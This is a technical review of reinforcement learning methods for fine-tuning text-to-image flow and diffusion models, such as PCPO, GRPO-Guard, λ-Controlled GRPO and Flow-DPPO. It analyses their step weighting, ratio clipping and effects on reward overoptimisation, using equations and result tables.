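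For flow models, equal treatment would require drastic changes to a carefully tuned sampler, so PCPO changes the loss. It replaces the native weight of step $i$ with

$$\tilde w(t_i)=\zeta\,\Delta t_i,\qquad \zeta=\sum_j w(t_j).$$

The step lengths add up to 1, so the new weights have the same total as the old ones. The constant $\zeta$ is 4.315 for Flow-GRPO's usual ten steps and 13.343 for 16 steps of DanceGRPO with $\eta=0.3$.

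The new weight goes inside the log-ratio, and the loss for one step becomes

$$\max\big(0,\ \xi|A|-A\log\tilde\rho\big),\qquad \log\tilde\rho=-\tilde w\,\delta v\cdot\epsilon-\tfrac12\tilde w^2\|\delta v\|^2,$$

with $\xi=0.0001$. For a good image the loss falls to zero once $\log\tilde\rho$ exceeds $\xi$, much as ordinary clipping works. TempFlow-GRPO's weight sits outside the clipped term and has no influence on which steps reach the limit, whereas PCPO's weight changes how far each step's velocity can move before its gradient stops.

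Using the logarithm also avoids a rounding error. Before the first update the ratio should be exactly 1, but Lee and Ye measured averages of 0.99997 to 0.99998. This small error uses up between a fifth and a third of the clipping range.

### PCPO's speed and clipping

Lee and Ye applied PCPO to DDPO, the policy-gradient method of Black and colleagues, and to DanceGRPO. The table gives the number of epochs needed to reach a fixed reward. BERTScore here measures how well a vision-language model's description of the image matches the prompt.

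| Baseline and reward | Baseline epochs | PCPO epochs | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, aesthetic score | 147 | 118 | 24.6% |
| DDPO, BERTScore | 191 | 146 | 30.8% |
| DanceGRPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4, HPSv2.1 | 236 | 188 | 25.5% |
| DanceGRPO on FLUX, HPSv2.1 | 209 | 148 | 41.2% |

The speedup is the ratio of the two epoch counts minus 1, so a 41.2% speedup means 29% fewer epochs. Each epoch takes no longer than a baseline epoch.

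PCPO's benefit varies a good deal with batch size and target. With half as many images per batch, PCPO reached the four aesthetic targets about twice as fast as DDPO. In the half-batch BERTScore run, it was 9.4% and 19.7% slower than DDPO at the two lowest targets and faster at the two highest.

PCPO also clipped a smaller and steadier fraction of steps than the baselines in every setting. When Lee and Ye added its parts to DDPO one at a time, each reduced clipping, but only the complete method brought the fraction to zero before the first update, when the two models are identical and nothing should be clipped. Changing the weights contributed most to the speedup. Lee and Ye ran this test only on DDPO with the aesthetic reward, so it doesn't show what produced the larger speedup on FLUX.

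### Fidelity and diversity

Lee and Ye claim that PCPO reduces model collapse, meaning a loss of both image quality and variety. For DDPO, they compared models at the same aesthetic score, using 50,000 images from each. For DanceGRPO, the PCPO model they compared had a somewhat higher reward than the baseline, which puts PCPO at a disadvantage.

The reference images came from the untrained model, so the two Fréchet distances, FID and its DINOv2 variant, measure how far training has moved the images from that model's output, and lower is better. LPIPS measures how different the images for one prompt look from each other. Each cell gives PCPO's estimated effect, with the p-value in brackets.

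| Measure | DDPO | DanceGRPO, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DanceGRPO, FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | −7.75 (0.047) | −6.73 (0.026) | −13.88 (0.001) |
| DINOv2 distance | −52.8 (0.247) | −64.5 (0.128) | −175.6 (0.001) |
| Inception Score | −0.241 (0.021) | −0.029 (0.499) | −0.184 (0.014) |
| LPIPS diversity | 0.004 (0.401) | −0.005 (0.102) | −0.002 (0.629) |

The evidence for less drift is strong on FLUX and weaker elsewhere. A p-value of 0.047 is weak support when it is one of twelve. Diversity did not change significantly in any of the three settings, and the estimated change was slightly negative in two. Lee and Ye point to a significant interaction in the DDPO runs ($p=0.008$), where PCPO's effect on diversity was larger with the bigger batch.

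Their use of the Inception Score is debatable. A higher score is normally better, but they read a lower one as a sign of less collapse because doubling the batch also lowered it. That inference is reasonable for 45 one-word animal prompts but less secure for DanceGRPO's open vocabulary, where they did not repeat the batch comparison.

Human evaluation supported PCPO more clearly. In 629 comparisons on FLUX, people preferred PCPO after 120 epochs to DanceGRPO after 180 epochs and after 240 epochs in every category.

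Scores on new prompts are a check on overoptimisation. After training on HPSv2.1, PCPO at epoch 120 scored higher than DanceGRPO at epoch 180 on both that reward and ImageReward. On captions from the MSCOCO dataset, PCPO's ImageReward score was 1.14, against 1.07 for DanceGRPO. Its CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, was lower on the same captions (0.369 against 0.373), and both methods scored below the untrained model's 0.382. On a second set of more complex prompts, PCPO kept the untrained model's CLIPScore of 0.398, while DanceGRPO fell to 0.387.

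### Are native weights an accident?

Lee and Ye defend their premise by analogy with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the return. For a Gaussian step, that gradient is $-w(t)\,\epsilon\cdot\nabla_\theta v_\theta$. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning*, also derive $w(t)$ as part of the exact score. Dividing out $w(t)$ therefore departs from REINFORCE. Lee and Ye take $\epsilon\cdot\nabla_\theta v_\theta$ alone to be the gradient and treat $w(t)$ as an incidental factor from the sampler.

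The exact gradient also doesn't need correcting on average. As shown earlier, when steps have equal influence, the unweighted objective already gives them credit in proportion to their length, exactly with Flow-GRPO's schedule and roughly with DanceGRPO's. This objection applies to PCPO's flow version and to noise-aware weighting under a shared advantage, but not to PCPO's diffusion version, which changes the sampler and then follows the exact gradient for the new sampler.

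A better argument for both methods is based on variance. Suppose that step $k$ has a true gradient of size $m_k$ and a scatter of $c_k$, that the true gradients all point the same way, and that the scatter is independent between steps. The weighted sum then has the highest ratio of signal to scatter when each weight is proportional to $m_k/c_k^2$. Under Flow-GRPO's schedule, with steps of equal influence, these best weights are proportional to $\sigma_t^2$. Noise-aware weighting on equal steps is proportional to $\sigma_t$, so it achieves part of the possible gain. For the nine steps from $t=0.9$ to $t=0.1$, it raises the ratio by 80%, about as much as tripling the number of images would. The best weights would raise it by 114%. Weighting the steps also biases the update, as explained earlier.

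The importance ratio makes late steps even noisier once the model has changed from the one that generated the samples. Wang, Priye and colleagues give the variance of the exact ratio as $e^\lambda-1$, where $\lambda$ is the path variance. Suppose the velocity changes equally at $t=0.9$ and $t=0.1$, and $\lambda$ is 0.05 at $t=0.9$. At $t=0.1$, $\lambda$ is 81 times as large, and the variance of the ratio rises from about 0.05 to about 56. Working implementations average log-probabilities over coordinates, which hides this growth.

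Their own remedy is a weight that reacts to how far each step has moved:

$$\min\Big(1,\ \sqrt{\tau/\hat\lambda}\Big),$$

where $\hat\lambda$ is the measured path variance per coordinate and $\tau$ a budget. It only ever damps a step. Just after sampling, $\hat\lambda$ is zero and every weight is 1, so the first update from each batch is free of the bias that a fixed weight brings.

The variance argument doesn't apply to every case in which the two methods helped. Under TempFlow-GRPO's seed grouping, the branching step causes all the reward differences in its group, so a late step is no noisier relative to its signal than an early one. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the sampler draws a single number from a Gaussian and the reward equals that number. The signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient estimate is then $1/\sqrt2$ however much noise the sampler adds. With seed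 grouping, the argument for the weight is that it offsets the distortion caused by separate normalisation.

PCPO's speedup over DanceGRPO is harder to explain. With constant noise, the scatter of a step's sampled gradient grows with $\sqrt{\Delta t}$ and its true gradient with $\Delta t$. If all steps have equal influence, the variance-minimising weight is therefore roughly constant, and the unweighted loss is already close to optimal. On ten shifted steps, PCPO's weights would lower the signal-to-scatter ratio by about 4%. Unless late steps influence the HPSv2.1 score more than early ones, lower variance in the sampled gradients can't explain why PCPO was 41% faster on FLUX. PCPO also introduced a logarithmic loss and changed the clipping, which are likelier causes.

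### Equal and unequal steps

The next table compares the two rules on ten steps. Each entry is the coefficient of the last step divided by that of the second, because the first step starts at pure noise, where Flow-GRPO's schedule is infinite. "Sampled" is the size of a single sampled term, and "expected" is its average under a shared advantage, for steps of equal influence. The shifted grid is the one described earlier, with short early steps and a last step six times as long as the second.

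| Sampler and grid | Sampled: no weight | Sampled: noise-aware | Sampled: PCPO | Expected: no weight | Expected: noise-aware | Expected: PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, equal | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Flow-GRPO, shifted | 22 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| DanceGRPO, equal | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| DanceGRPO, shifted | 2.8 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 17 | 15 |

With Flow-GRPO's schedule, the PCPO and TempFlow-GRPO rules differ only in overall scale on any grid. PCPO preserves the total of the native weights, while TempFlow-GRPO preserves the average multiplier, so PCPO's terms are about 1.5 times larger on the shifted grid.

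With DanceGRPO's constant noise and shifted steps, both rules favour late steps, because a longer step also injects more noise. Whether each rule favours early or late steps therefore depends on the sampler.

Lee and Ye argue that their principle and He and colleagues' heuristic conflict under DanceGRPO's sampler, whose early steps are short and noisy. The heuristic would give those steps even more weight, while their principle would give them less. To test this, they trained FLUX with the same weight at every step, which gives early steps relatively more weight than DanceGRPO's native weights do. Training was slightly faster at first than with the native weights, but later fell behind.

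The experiment is useful evidence against the verbal advice to prioritise noisy, early steps in that sampler, but it doesn't test TempFlow-GRPO's formula. Multiplying by $\eta\sqrt{\Delta t}$, as the formula does, would have strengthened the late steps there slightly more than PCPO does, rather than weighting all steps equally.

### Changing the sampler instead of the loss

Several papers from 2026 alter the noise itself. This changes the native weights without biasing the gradient, though it also changes which images the model trains on.

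Flow-GRPO's native weight contains the factor $1/a+a/2$, which is smallest at $a=\sqrt2$. Raising the noise strength from 0.7 to $\sqrt2$ therefore lowers every step's weight by 20%. Wu and colleagues solve the same problem for steps of any length. They consider samplers that go from flow time $t$ to $s$ by

$$x_s=(1-s)\,\hat x_0+\beta\,\hat\epsilon+\alpha\,\xi,\qquad \alpha^2+\beta^2=s^2,$$

where $\hat x_0$ and $\hat\epsilon$ are the network's estimates of the finished image and the original noise, and $\xi$ is fresh noise. The constraint fixes the total amount of noise and leaves open how much of it is new. They choose the split for which a given change in velocity causes the smallest KL divergence, which is also the split with the smallest native weight:

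$$\beta=\frac{s^2(1-t)}{t(1-s)},\qquad w=\frac{\sqrt{(t-s)(t+s-2ts)}}{s}.$$

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRECISE*, start from the quality of the samples. Flow-GRPO's sampler holds the predicted velocity fixed during a step even though the fresh noise changes it, and so leaves too much noise behind. If every training image were identical, a step from $t=0.9$ to $t=0.8$ at $a=0.7$ would end with 8% more noise than it should. Zou and colleagues hold the estimate of the finished image fixed instead, since that estimate changes less when noise is added. Solving their equation gives

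$$\beta=s\left(\frac{s(1-t)}{t(1-s)}\right)^{a^2/2}.$$

They recommend a noise strength around $\sqrt2$, because the denoising needed to remove the injected noise then equals the ordinary denoising. At exactly $\sqrt2$ the formula matches that of Wu and colleagues, so two unrelated criteria lead to the same sampler.

PRECISE works with any policy-gradient objective. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a FLUX.2 model, it matched earlier samplers' best scores on the training reward in 13.1% to 53.2% less training time. Zou and colleagues describe its scores on metrics not used in training only as competitive.

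Deng and colleagues adjust the noise strength $a$ separately at each step, after finding that fixed values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 all produced unbalanced gains. Reducing the noise at a late step also makes its log-ratio more sensitive. Halving $a$ from 0.7 to 0.35, for example, multiplies the step's native weight in the gradient by 1.7.

The weights remain unequal under all of these choices. With steps of 0.1, Wu and colleagues' sampler still gives the step at $t=0.2$ eight times the native weight of the step at $t=0.9$. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) also reports that gradient sizes vary by orders of magnitude even after the sampler's noise is corrected, and it divides each step's gradient by a scale computed from the sampler.

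Wu and colleagues also multiply the policy term by $1/w$ and the KL penalty by $1/w^2$, because the penalty contains the square of the native weight. TempFlow-GRPO reweights only the policy term, so its penalty still restrains late steps much more than early ones.

They tested the sampler and the policy weight separately on a version of Qwen-Image that generates in four steps, with HPSv3 as the reward. The baseline was coefficients-preserving sampling, which uses one fixed noise split for all steps.

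| Sampler | Without policy weight | With policy weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients-preserving sampling | 13.69 | 13.90 |
| Wu and colleagues' sampler | 13.61 | 14.05 |

The weight improved both samplers, and the new sampler scored higher than the other only with it. The differences between the samplers are small and are in the training reward only. When five people compared 20 image pairs blind, the new sampler with its weights received 58% of the votes for overall preference.

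## Repairing ratio clipping, and the effect on overoptimisation

A step's weight sets how strongly each sampled image updates the network, and clipping determines when those updates stop. Flow-GRPO clips the importance ratio to the same range at every step, but the mean and spread of the log-ratio depend on the path variance λ, which can be many times larger at late steps than at early ones. GRPO-Guard, λ-Controlled GRPO and Flow-DPPO each replace this rule with a different one.

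### One clipping range for every step

When the code averages log-probabilities over the $D$ coordinates of an image, the log-ratio has mean $-\lambda/2D$ and standard deviation $\sqrt\lambda/D$. With a clipping range of $\varepsilon$, the shares of sampled steps that leave the range are about

$$\text{below: }\Phi\Big(\frac{\lambda/2-\varepsilon D}{\sqrt\lambda}\Big),\qquad \text{above: }\Phi\Big(-\frac{\lambda/2+\varepsilon D}{\sqrt\lambda}\Big),$$

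where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. The table applies this to Flow-GRPO's range of 0.0001 and its noise schedule, with ten equal steps and 65,536 coordinates, the size of the image latent in *FewStepRL* (2026). It supposes that training has changed the velocity equally at every step, and by enough to make λ equal 0.25 at $t=0.9$.

| Flow time $t$ | λ | Below the lower limit | Above the upper limit |
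|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 5.25 | 4% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 20.25 | 79% | 0.01% |

The lower limit has no effect at early steps and a large effect at the last one. The ratio almost never reaches the upper limit, however far the model moves, because a larger λ widens the spread of the log-ratio but also lowers its average. The upper limit lies $(\lambda/2+\varepsilon D)/\sqrt\lambda$ standard deviations above that average. This distance never falls below $\sqrt{2\varepsilon D}$, which is 3.6 here, so at most one sampled step in 7,000 can cross the limit.

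Wang, Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted clipped ratios in Flow-GRPO. Many ratios fell below the lower limit, but only at the final trained step, and none exceeded the upper limit at any step.

Only the upper clipping limit restrains updates from good images, so Wang, Liang and colleagues conclude that overconfident updates from these images go unchecked and cause the model to overoptimise.

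The algebra in Ping and colleagues gives a reason to doubt part of this explanation. To first order, an update from a good image moves the model further from the sampling model only if the step's full log-ratio exceeds $\lambda/2$. This formula treats the mean of each step as a free quantity and ignores the effects of sharing one network. In the last row of the table, fewer than one sample in 100,000 exceeds that threshold. The unclipped good images therefore nearly always move the model back towards the sampling model, while the lower limit removes bad images that would move it away. So the lopsided clipping may restrain late steps fairly well, but at early steps neither limit clips anything. Wang, Liang and colleagues also attribute overoptimisation to these unrestrained early steps, and that part of their explanation seems stronger.

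Flow-GRPO's clipping range of 0.0001 corresponds to 6.6 on the full log-ratio, which lets the exact ratio vary between 1/700 and 700. *FewStepRL* defends averaging over coordinates on the grounds that the full sum can overflow the computer's number format. *Dynamic-TreeRPO* (2025) also notes that a fixed range puts the same limit on every step, but it makes the limits depend on each image's reward, so the mismatch between steps remains.

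### GRPO-Guard's normalised ratio

GRPO-Guard corrects the log-ratio before clipping it. With $s$ for the standard deviation of a step's noise and $d$ for the shift in its mean, the corrected log-ratio is

$$\log\hat\rho=s\Big(\log\rho+\frac\lambda2\Big)=d\cdot\epsilon.$$

Adding $\lambda/2$ to the log-ratio moves its average to zero, so good images can reach the upper limit as easily as bad ones reach the lower limit. Multiplying by $s$ cancels the division by the noise. The corrected log-ratio then has a spread of $\|d\|$, the distance the mean moved, so it still reflects how much the model has changed. With equal steps and Flow-GRPO's schedule, equal changes in velocity give equal spreads. On the shifted grid, the spread still grows with step length, increasing about sixfold from the second step to the last.

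Wang, Liang and colleagues pair this with a clipping range of 0.000002, or 0.000004 when training on PickScore. If their code also averages over coordinates, as such small numbers suggest, the smaller range would clip about 35% of samples on each side at every step in the example above. GRPO-Guard therefore clips both much more strictly and more evenly than Flow-GRPO. Its measured clip fractions were roughly equal on the two sides and steady across steps.

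Multiplying the log-ratio by $s$ also changes the gradient. It turns Flow-GRPO's native weight into a constant times the step length $\Delta t$, as TempFlow-GRPO's noise-aware weight does. GRPO-Guard then divides each step's loss by $\Delta t$, which should make the sampled gradients equal in size across steps. In practice, the ratio of the largest gradient to the smallest fell from 20 to about 2.5.

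The formula published for DanceGRPO seems to contain an error. DanceGRPO's native weight includes a factor $1+\eta^2(1-t)/2t$, where $\eta$ is the constant noise level, and the formula multiplies the loss by this factor again instead of dividing by it. With $\eta=0.3$ and ten equal steps, this would leave sampled gradients twice as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$.

### Proxy and gold scores

Wang, Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without their changes to Flow-GRPO, and FLUX with and without their changes to DanceGRPO. No run used a KL penalty. Their gold score is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward (another model of human preference), each divided by the model's score before this training, so 1.00 means no change.

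| Model and proxy task | Training steps | Proxy, baseline | Proxy, GRPO-Guard | Gold, baseline | Gold, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium, GenEval | 1,860 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5 Medium, text rendering | 480 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5 Medium, PickScore | 1,020 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, GenEval | 1,260 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, text rendering | 540 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

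The proxy scores within each row are close enough for a fair comparison of the gold scores. GRPO-Guard prevented nearly all of the drop in gold score from training on text rendering, and on FLUX the gold score ended slightly above its starting point. On Stable Diffusion with GenEval, it prevented only about a third of the drop. ImageReward in that run was 0.87 with GRPO-Guard and 0.85 without it, compared with 1.06 for the untrained model.

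GRPO-Guard also preserved abilities outside the training task better than Flow-GRPO. After training on text rendering, Flow-GRPO's GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52, while GRPO-Guard's was 0.65. As training went on, Flow-GRPO's images filled with lettering until little else from the prompt was visible.

In the PickScore run, the gold scores rose under both methods, even though Flow-GRPO distorted bodies and drew nearly identical faces from different random starts. The scores did not measure this loss of variety.

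People also compared 100 pairs of images from the GenEval and text-rendering runs. Wang, Liang and colleagues report a clear preference for GRPO-Guard on image quality and overall quality, but don't claim one on prompt alignment, which the raters also judged.

GRPO-Guard also used a lower learning rate (0.0001 on Stable Diffusion and 0.0002 on FLUX) than the baselines (0.0003). Part of the benefit may therefore come from smaller updates, and measuring that part would require running plain Flow-GRPO at the lower rates.

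### The ablation of noise-aware weighting

One experiment in the GRPO-Guard paper is directly relevant to weighting. It compared five versions of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text rendering, each for 480 steps. Three versions added GRPO-Guard's changes one after another, and one applied TempFlow-GRPO's weight to ordinary Flow-GRPO. The gradient column gives the sampler-dependent part of a sampled gradient, just after sampling.

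| Version | Log-ratio | Weight on the loss | Sampled gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Unchanged | 1 | $\sqrt{\Delta t}/\sigma_t$ | Gold score falls as the proxy rises |
| Noise-aware weight | Unchanged | $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$ | $\Delta t$ | Much faster, but overoptimises much earlier |
| Recentred | $+\lambda/2$ | 1 | $\sqrt{\Delta t}/\sigma_t$ | Gold score falls much less |
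| Recentred and rescaled | $+\lambda/2$, times $s$ | 1 | $\Delta t$ | Gold score falls less still; proxy rises slightly more slowly |
| GRPO-Guard | $+\lambda/2$, times $s$ | $1/\Delta t$ | Constant | Proxy rises moderately faster; gold score falls much less than Flow-GRPO's |

With the noise-aware weight, the proxy score rose considerably faster than in plain Flow-GRPO, but the gold score then dropped rapidly. Wang, Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to the factor $\Delta t$ that remains in the gradient, which they say lets the longest steps dominate, so that the model overfits to their noise levels.

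The other versions make this explanation doubtful. Recentring and rescaling the log-ratio reduced overoptimisation, yet leaves the same factor $\Delta t$ in the gradient as the noise-aware weight. A general emphasis on early steps can't be the cause either. Under a shared advantage and before any clipping, GRPO-Guard's expected gradient favours early steps at least as strongly as the noise-aware weight does. For steps of equal influence on the shifted grid, the last step's expected gradient is 1.7 times the second step's with the noise-aware weight and 0.27 times with GRPO-Guard.

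The remaining difference is in clipping. The noise-aware weight multiplies the loss outside the clipped term, so it strengthens updates at early steps, where Flow-GRPO's clipping range has no effect. GRPO-Guard also strengthens these updates, but its clipping can stop them. If this reading is right, a noise-aware weight is risky mainly when clipping doesn't work at early steps. The versions may also have used different learning rates, since the paper lists the lower rate only for the full GRPO-Guard method.

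The result is also weaker than it appears because "earlier" is measured in training steps. A method that learns twice as fast would reach the same stage of overoptimisation in half the steps, even if it were no more prone to overoptimisation. Plotting gold scores against proxy scores would distinguish faster learning from a greater tendency to overoptimise, but the ablation plots both scores against training steps.

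The experiment covers one task, one model and 480 steps. Its text-rendering reward is narrow, and a model can satisfy it by covering the picture with letters. The experiment also does not test the complete TempFlow-GRPO, which uses seed grouping to avoid counting the injected noise twice in the weight.

### λ-Controlled GRPO

Wang, Priye and colleagues object that GRPO-Guard corrects the ratios without asking how much movement each step can bear. Their method, λ-Controlled GRPO, computes λ from the means of the two models, which training already has in memory, and uses it twice. It first standardises the averaged log-ratio $y$ with its predicted mean and standard deviation, then rebuilds a ratio with a chosen spread:

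$$z=\frac{y+\lambda/2D}{\sqrt{\lambda/D^2+\text{a small constant}}},\qquad \tilde\rho=\exp\big(\varepsilon z-\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\big).$$

The clipping range $\varepsilon$ also serves as the spread, which avoids an extra setting. The rebuilt ratio averages 1 at every step if $z$ is a standard Gaussian.

Full standardisation removes the information about how far the model has moved, because it divides by the standard deviation. GRPO-Guard's milder correction avoids this problem. Apart from the effect of the small constant, about 32% of the rebuilt ratios should lie outside the clipping range however far the model has moved. Clipping then trims the more extreme samples but no longer limits how far the model moves.

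That task falls to the damping weight described in the previous section, which shrinks a step's loss once its λ per coordinate exceeds a budget $\tau$. The budget comes from a target $q$ for the share of samples that should remain useful over the late steps:

$$\tau=-\frac{\log q}{\text{number of late steps}}.$$

For text rendering, Wang, Priye and colleagues set $q$ to 0.95 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, which gives a budget of 0.0103 per step over five late steps. For PickScore they use 0.99 and 0.1, which gives 0.0020. However, the formula for useful samples applies to the full λ, whereas the budget limits λ per coordinate. In a latent with 65,536 coordinates, a budget of 0.0020 means a full λ of about 130, at which exact importance ratios would leave practically no useful samples. The budget still works as a tunable limit, but $q$ doesn't measure the fraction of useful samples.

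In the main experiments, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a single GPU and compared the method with GRPO-Guard's ratio normalisation. They used 256 prompts to choose a checkpoint for each method and tested it on 762 others.

| Reward and measure | Ratio normalisation | λ-Controlled GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text rendering: reward | 0.563 | 0.583 |
| Text rendering: exact matches | 13.0% | 14.4% |
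| Text rendering: target text found in the image | 19.3% | 22.8% |
| PickScore | 0.828 | 0.836 |

The gain in exact matches is 11 of the 762 prompts. On the 256 validation prompts, ratio normalisation had a higher text-rendering reward, 0.574 against 0.566, but fewer exact matches. Late-step λ stayed at about 3% of the budget in this run, so damping can have contributed little. The gains probably came from the rebuilt ratio.

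The PickScore result is more certain. λ-Controlled GRPO won on 61.3% of prompts, with an average gain of 0.0075 (95% confidence interval 0.0059 to 0.0092). It improved at each successive checkpoint, while ratio normalisation's score on the validation prompts fell from 0.833 after 40 steps to 0.827 after 60 and 0.813 after 80.

Wang, Priye and colleagues link this decline to late-step λ, which reached 3.4 times the budget by step 80. But the score had already dropped by step 60, when late-step λ was only about 3% of the budget. λ-Controlled GRPO also exceeded the budget, by a factor of 2.3 at step 40 and 1.7 at step 80, but its score did not decline. Excess path variance may have made the problem worse, but these figures don't support it as the sole cause.

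λ-Controlled GRPO's advantage mostly disappeared in single runs on FLUX. It scored 0.8429 on PickScore, compared with 0.8430 for untuned Flow-GRPO and 0.8383 for ratio normalisation. On text rendering, it led by about 0.015, but the confidence intervals included zero, and on GenEval the three methods were statistically indistinguishable. The share of clipped ratios fell from around 90% or more to between 6% and 10% on every task. This is largely due to how the method constructs its ratios, and Wang, Priye and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are not directly comparable.

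None of these experiments reports gold scores, so they don't show whether λ-Controlled GRPO reduces overoptimisation. The training reward itself declined under ratio normalisation, which suggests unstable training.

### Flow-DPPO's limit on divergence

Ping and colleagues reject ratio clipping altogether, because each ratio depends on one random draw as well as on how far the model has moved. At $\lambda=1$, about 86% of exact ratios fall outside an ordinary clipping range of 0.2, although the model has moved equally far for every ratio.

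The noise matters most when the model has moved little. The standard deviation of the log-ratio is $2/\sqrt\lambda$ times the size of its mean, whether or not the code averages over coordinates. This factor is 20 at $\lambda=0.01$, but only about a fifth at $\lambda\approx 89$, the value estimated earlier for a toy model. When the model has moved that far, the ratio's main fault is its downward bias, which recentring removes.

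Flow-DPPO measures the movement directly, as the KL divergence $\|d\|^2/2s^2$. The method drops a sampled step from the loss when two conditions hold:

- The divergence exceeds a threshold $\delta$.
- The update would push the ratio further from 1, because a good image already has a ratio above 1 or a bad image one below 1.

Updates in the other direction are always allowed, so a model that has moved too far can return. When Ping and colleagues removed the second condition and blocked every step over the threshold, training collapsed. The ratio still determines the direction, and they show that this is accurate only for small divergences. They derive better rules but do not test them.

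GRPO-Guard and Flow-DPPO treat late steps differently. GRPO-Guard removes the sampler's noise level from the ratio, so equal movements of the mean count equally. Flow-DPPO keeps the division by $2s^2$, which makes the same movement count for more at a late step. Ping and colleagues want this stricter limit because they believe it prevents collapse. However, their pseudocode omits the division and compares the plain squared distance with the threshold, which would be much closer to how GRPO-Guard treats the steps.

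They also retested GRPO-Guard. The table gives results for models trained only on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval. It also gives the models' PickScore on a separate set of prompts, which serves as a gold score.

| Method | SD3.5 Medium: GenEval2 | SD3.5 Medium: PickScore | FLUX.2: GenEval2 | FLUX.2: PickScore | FLUX.1: GenEval2 | FLUX.1: PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.4 | 19.99 | 25.4 | 20.05 | 23.3 | 21.91 |
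| Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 19.33 | 84.5 | 20.84 | 87.8 | 21.85 |
| GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 19.94 | 82.8 | 18.45 | 87.6 | 21.03 |
| Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 20.45 | 85.1 | 21.27 | 90.7 | 21.60 |

On Stable Diffusion, GRPO-Guard beat Flow-GRPO by a wide margin on both the proxy and gold scores. On the two FLUX models, its proxy scores were slightly lower than Flow-GRPO's and its gold scores were clearly lower. On FLUX.2, its gold score ended well below the untrained model's. HPSv2 gave the same ranking of the two methods on all three models.

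These runs may not have given GRPO-Guard a fair test. All methods added noise at only three steps, drawn at random from the first half of generation, so no method trained the late steps where Flow-GRPO clips most. The learning rate was 0.0003, higher than in the original GRPO-Guard experiments on either model, and the clipping range was the looser one that those experiments used only for PickScore. Even so, the results show that the original benefit depends on the setup.

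Flow-DPPO had the best gold score on Stable Diffusion and FLUX.2 but scored lower than Flow-GRPO on FLUX.1. When Ping and colleagues trained twice on each batch of images from Stable Diffusion, Flow-DPPO kept improving, while methods with ratio clipping levelled off or got worse.

### An earlier explanation: ignoring the order of steps

Before these methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, traced overoptimisation to the use of one final reward for the whole path. Their argument was that a reward that ignores the order of denoising steps doesn't match the way a diffusion model works, and that the model may therefore overfit it. Their method, Temporal Diffusion Policy Optimization (TDPO), gives each step the reward

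$$R(x_0)-\hat R(x_t),$$

where $\hat R$ is a small network, called a critic, that learns to predict the final reward from the partly denoised image.

On average, TDPO still credits each step according to the final reward, because the prediction is a baseline fixed before the sampler draws the step's noise. Using the prediction therefore changes less than the argument implies.

TDPO also updates the network separately for each denoising step, making 100 updates per round, while the standard version of Black and colleagues' method makes two. Zhang and colleagues ran Black and colleagues' method at both frequencies on Stable Diffusion 1.4. With 100 updates, it learned faster but overoptimised more, so the number of updates per batch of images affects both learning speed and overoptimisation, even when the reward and step weights stay the same.

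The TDPO evaluation plotted held-out scores against the training reward, which improves on training curves because it compares methods at the same training reward. Models trained on aesthetic quality were checked with ImageReward, those trained on HPSv2 with PickScore, and those trained on PickScore with HPSv2. TDPO kept higher held-out scores than both versions of Black and colleagues' method and AlignProp, which passes the reward model's gradient back through the sampler.

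The order of steps does not easily explain why periodically resetting the critic's active neurons reduced overoptimisation, while resetting its inactive ones increased it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that active neurons retain patterns learned early in training. The critic's inaccuracy may therefore partly explain the reduced overoptimisation, although a better critic should estimate each step's contribution more precisely.

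### Slower drift and a flawed reward

Clipping limits how far the current model can move from the one that generated the latest batch. This reference model is replaced with each new batch, so many small updates can add up to an arbitrarily large change from the original model. Clipping also leaves the reward unchanged, so an image that exploits a flaw in the reward still receives a high advantage. Ping and colleagues prove that small enough changes at each step guarantee an improvement, but only in the expected proxy reward.

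Better clipping can still raise gold scores by reducing changes to the model that are unrelated to the reward. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares its method with Flow-GRPO at matched rewards and finds that Flow-GRPO changes the style of images more. It attributes the style change to noisy updates, which keep altering the model at random until it reaches a given reward. GRPO-Guard's higher gold scores at nearly equal proxy scores are consistent with this explanation. They also mean that GRPO-Guard did more than stop training earlier, which would have left the relation between gold and proxy scores unchanged.

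A KL penalty may have much the same effect as stopping training early. In experiments on language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the penalty made training settle sooner, but that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from the original, whatever the penalty's strength. The paper also reports that PPO's limit on movement from a recent model seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but does not explain why.

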